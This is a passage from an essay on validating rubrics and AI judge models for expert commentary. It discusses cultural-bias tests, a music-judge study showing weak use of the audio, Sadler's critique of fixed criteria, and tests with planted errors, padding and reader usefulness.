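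Yu and colleagues removed the culture label from 50 critiques to check whether the judge was reacting to the name of a culture. This is a weak test, because the text usually reveals the culture. A critique that discusses spirit resonance or the Ming dynasty is plainly about Chinese art, and so is the expert's text beside it. If the scores stay the same without the label, the label isn't causing the gap, but the judge may still be treating the cultures differently.

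Commentary B would allow a stronger test, because it never mentions a culture or a period. A researcher could tell the judge that B describes a Chinese painting, then tell it that B describes an English one, without supplying a picture or expert text that would reveal the actual tradition. The judge should give the quality of writing the same level both times. The researcher could also insert equally serious dating errors into good critiques from each tradition. If the judge lowers the score more for a wrong dynasty in a Chinese critique than for a wrong century in a Western one, it is probably biased.

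Experts in each tradition could also score the models' critiques without seeing the judge's scores. If they find the same gap, the models are probably weaker on non-Western art. That conclusion assumes that experts in different traditions are equally strict, which is hard to arrange. A few people who know two traditions well could score critiques from both.

### Does the judge use the work at all?

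A model that judges commentary may rely on the text and ignore the picture. Researchers can test for this by withholding the picture from the judge, as the photo-critique study did with the models that wrote the critiques.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?*, tested five openly available judge models in this way. The judges rated AI-generated music, but the method would transfer easily to commentary on music. They used 2,748 clips by 31 music generators. Music experts from a group of fourteen had rated each clip for musical quality and for how well it matched its written prompt.

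The judges' quality scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.11 to 0.31 when the judges had the recording, and at only 0.01 to 0.05 when they had just the prompt. The judges were therefore using the recordings, but even the best judge was far below the 0.61 correlation between a single expert and the average of the other experts.

This result depended partly on the wording of the instructions. The researchers tried two other wordings on 300 clips. For every judge, at least one of these wordings produced no clear benefit from hearing the music.

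Using the recording is only a minimum requirement. In another test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski secretly replaced each clip with another generator's clip for the same prompt. If a judge measures quality, its score should follow the experts' rating of the new clip. All five judges' scores followed the new clip when they rated the match with the prompt, but only two clearly did when they rated quality.

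The strongest judge, Qwen3-Omni, was one of those two, but its quality score seems to have measured mostly whether the music matched the prompt. When the researchers used both expert ratings to predict that score, the rating for matching the prompt had a weight of 0.37 and the rating for quality only 0.07. The exact split is uncertain because the experts' two ratings were closely correlated (0.74 among clips by the same generator). Still, a benchmark that published this score as "musical quality" would be mislabeling it.

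A researcher could test a judge of art commentary by having it score the same texts with the right picture, with no picture, and with a picture of bamboo. With the bamboo picture, commentary A should lose most of its points for description, because there is no plum branch to describe. Its score for expression should stay the same. If the description score doesn't change either, the judge is scoring how convincing a description sounds. The judge shouldn't have an expert's text during this test, because that text could reveal what the right picture shows.

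### Merits that no list foresees

A judge could pass these tests and still miss expertise that the rubric doesn't mention. Sadler argues that this will always happen with complex work. Published lists of criteria for essays usually contain 6 to 12 items, while Sadler assembled a pool of more than 50 that was still incomplete. Any usable list is therefore a sample, and some essays will have important qualities that it leaves out.

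Teachers notice this when their overall judgment differs from the total. Sadler describes essays that a teacher finds brilliant although they aren't outstanding on every criterion, and others that do well on every criterion but seem mediocre. Sometimes the teacher can name the quality missing from the criteria but can't give credit for it, because students were told only the listed criteria would count. Many teachers then quietly adjust the criterion scores until the total matches the grade they think the essay deserves.

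These observations come from Sadler's conversations with academics, so they don't show how often such cases occur. They do lead to a demanding test of a rubric, which is to try to find or write an outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion and a mediocre work that does. If either attempt succeeds, the criteria don't fully capture quality.

The plum checklist fails the second search because the 20-word notes met every positive criterion without being a proper commentary. It would probably fail the first too, because an excellent essay on why the artist left most of the paper empty might never mention the brush technique or the date.

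Sadler concludes that holistic judgment should be reconsidered. But nobody can check a standard that hasn't been stated. A curator who calls an essay brilliant may have noticed an original idea, but may also be responding to elegant prose or a view they already held. The readers in the 1961 study judged essays as wholes and disagreed widely.

A rubric can leave room for unforeseen merits and still require reasons. Sadler accepts that any explanation of a judgment has to refer to criteria, even when the judgment came first. Experts could give an overall mark before they see the rubric, then explain in writing any clear difference between that mark and the rubric's total. Other experts can then check the reason against the commentary. If "makes something of the empty paper" is a good reason, the rubric's author can add it to the rubric.

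A teacher can't fairly change the criteria after students have handed in their essays, but a benchmark team can revise its rubric and rescore all the old commentaries. The revised rubric will still be incomplete, so the team should keep collecting overall marks.

### The evidence a rubric needs

Messick recommends combining several kinds of evidence, including comparisons of experts with novices, experiments that should change the score, and links with outcomes that matter. For expert commentary, four tests would cover most of this:

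| Expected result | Test with the plum painting | What a failure could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Experts outscore novices | Curators and first-year students write under the same word limit | The rubric rewards something that students do equally well |
| A planted error lowers the right dimension | Change "resilience" to "wealth" in commentary A | The judge misses the error, or penalizes it everywhere |
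| Padding doesn't raise the total | Add three true but empty sentences to commentary B | The rubric rewards length |
| Scores predict usefulness | Visitors read a commentary and then explain the picture themselves | High-scoring texts don't help their readers |

Comparing curators with students needs care, because curators may also write better. A researcher could have a language model improve the students' prose without adding any ideas or facts, then score both versions. The editing should raise the scores for expression but not those for symbolism or historical accuracy. If the polished texts score as high as the curators' texts on every dimension, the rubric was measuring fluency. The curators in this test shouldn't be the ones who wrote the rubric, since they would naturally cover the points they listed.

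A planted error should affect only the score for the dimension it belongs to, like the corrected date in the protocol for testing judges. If "wealth" replaces "resilience" in commentary A, its symbolism score should drop from level 4 to level 1. If the loss is instead spread over every dimension, the mean can still fall by the right amount, but the profile will be misleading.

Padding must add words without adding anything of value. "This is a picture that rewards attention" would be suitable for commentary B, but a sentence on what the plum means would not, because it would deserve credit. Adding three sentences of padding might even lower the expression score under a good rubric, since that scale rewards clear writing without wasted sentences. The test should also use padding that sounds learned. A sentence that mentions spirit resonance without connecting it to the picture would raise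 a keyword score and might raise a judge model's score too.

Usefulness takes the most work to measure of the four, and it depends on the reader. A museum could give visitors one of several commentaries at random and ask them a week later what they remember about the painting. A photography teacher could check whether students' next pictures improve after different critiques. For radiology, the test might be whether doctors make better decisions with one report than with another. If higher-scoring commentaries also do better in these tests, the scores measure something useful.

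However, a useful commentary isn't always an expert one. Visitors might remember more from a simple text with one vivid idea than from a curator's essay, even if the simple text names the wrong dynasty. They would have no way of knowing about the error, so usefulness can't replace the expert's check for accuracy. Scores for symbolism ought also to predict whether visitors can explain the plum's meaning, and scores for description ought to predict what they remember seeing. If scores for expression predict both better, clear writing may be helping readers more than the expertise the rubric is supposed to measure.
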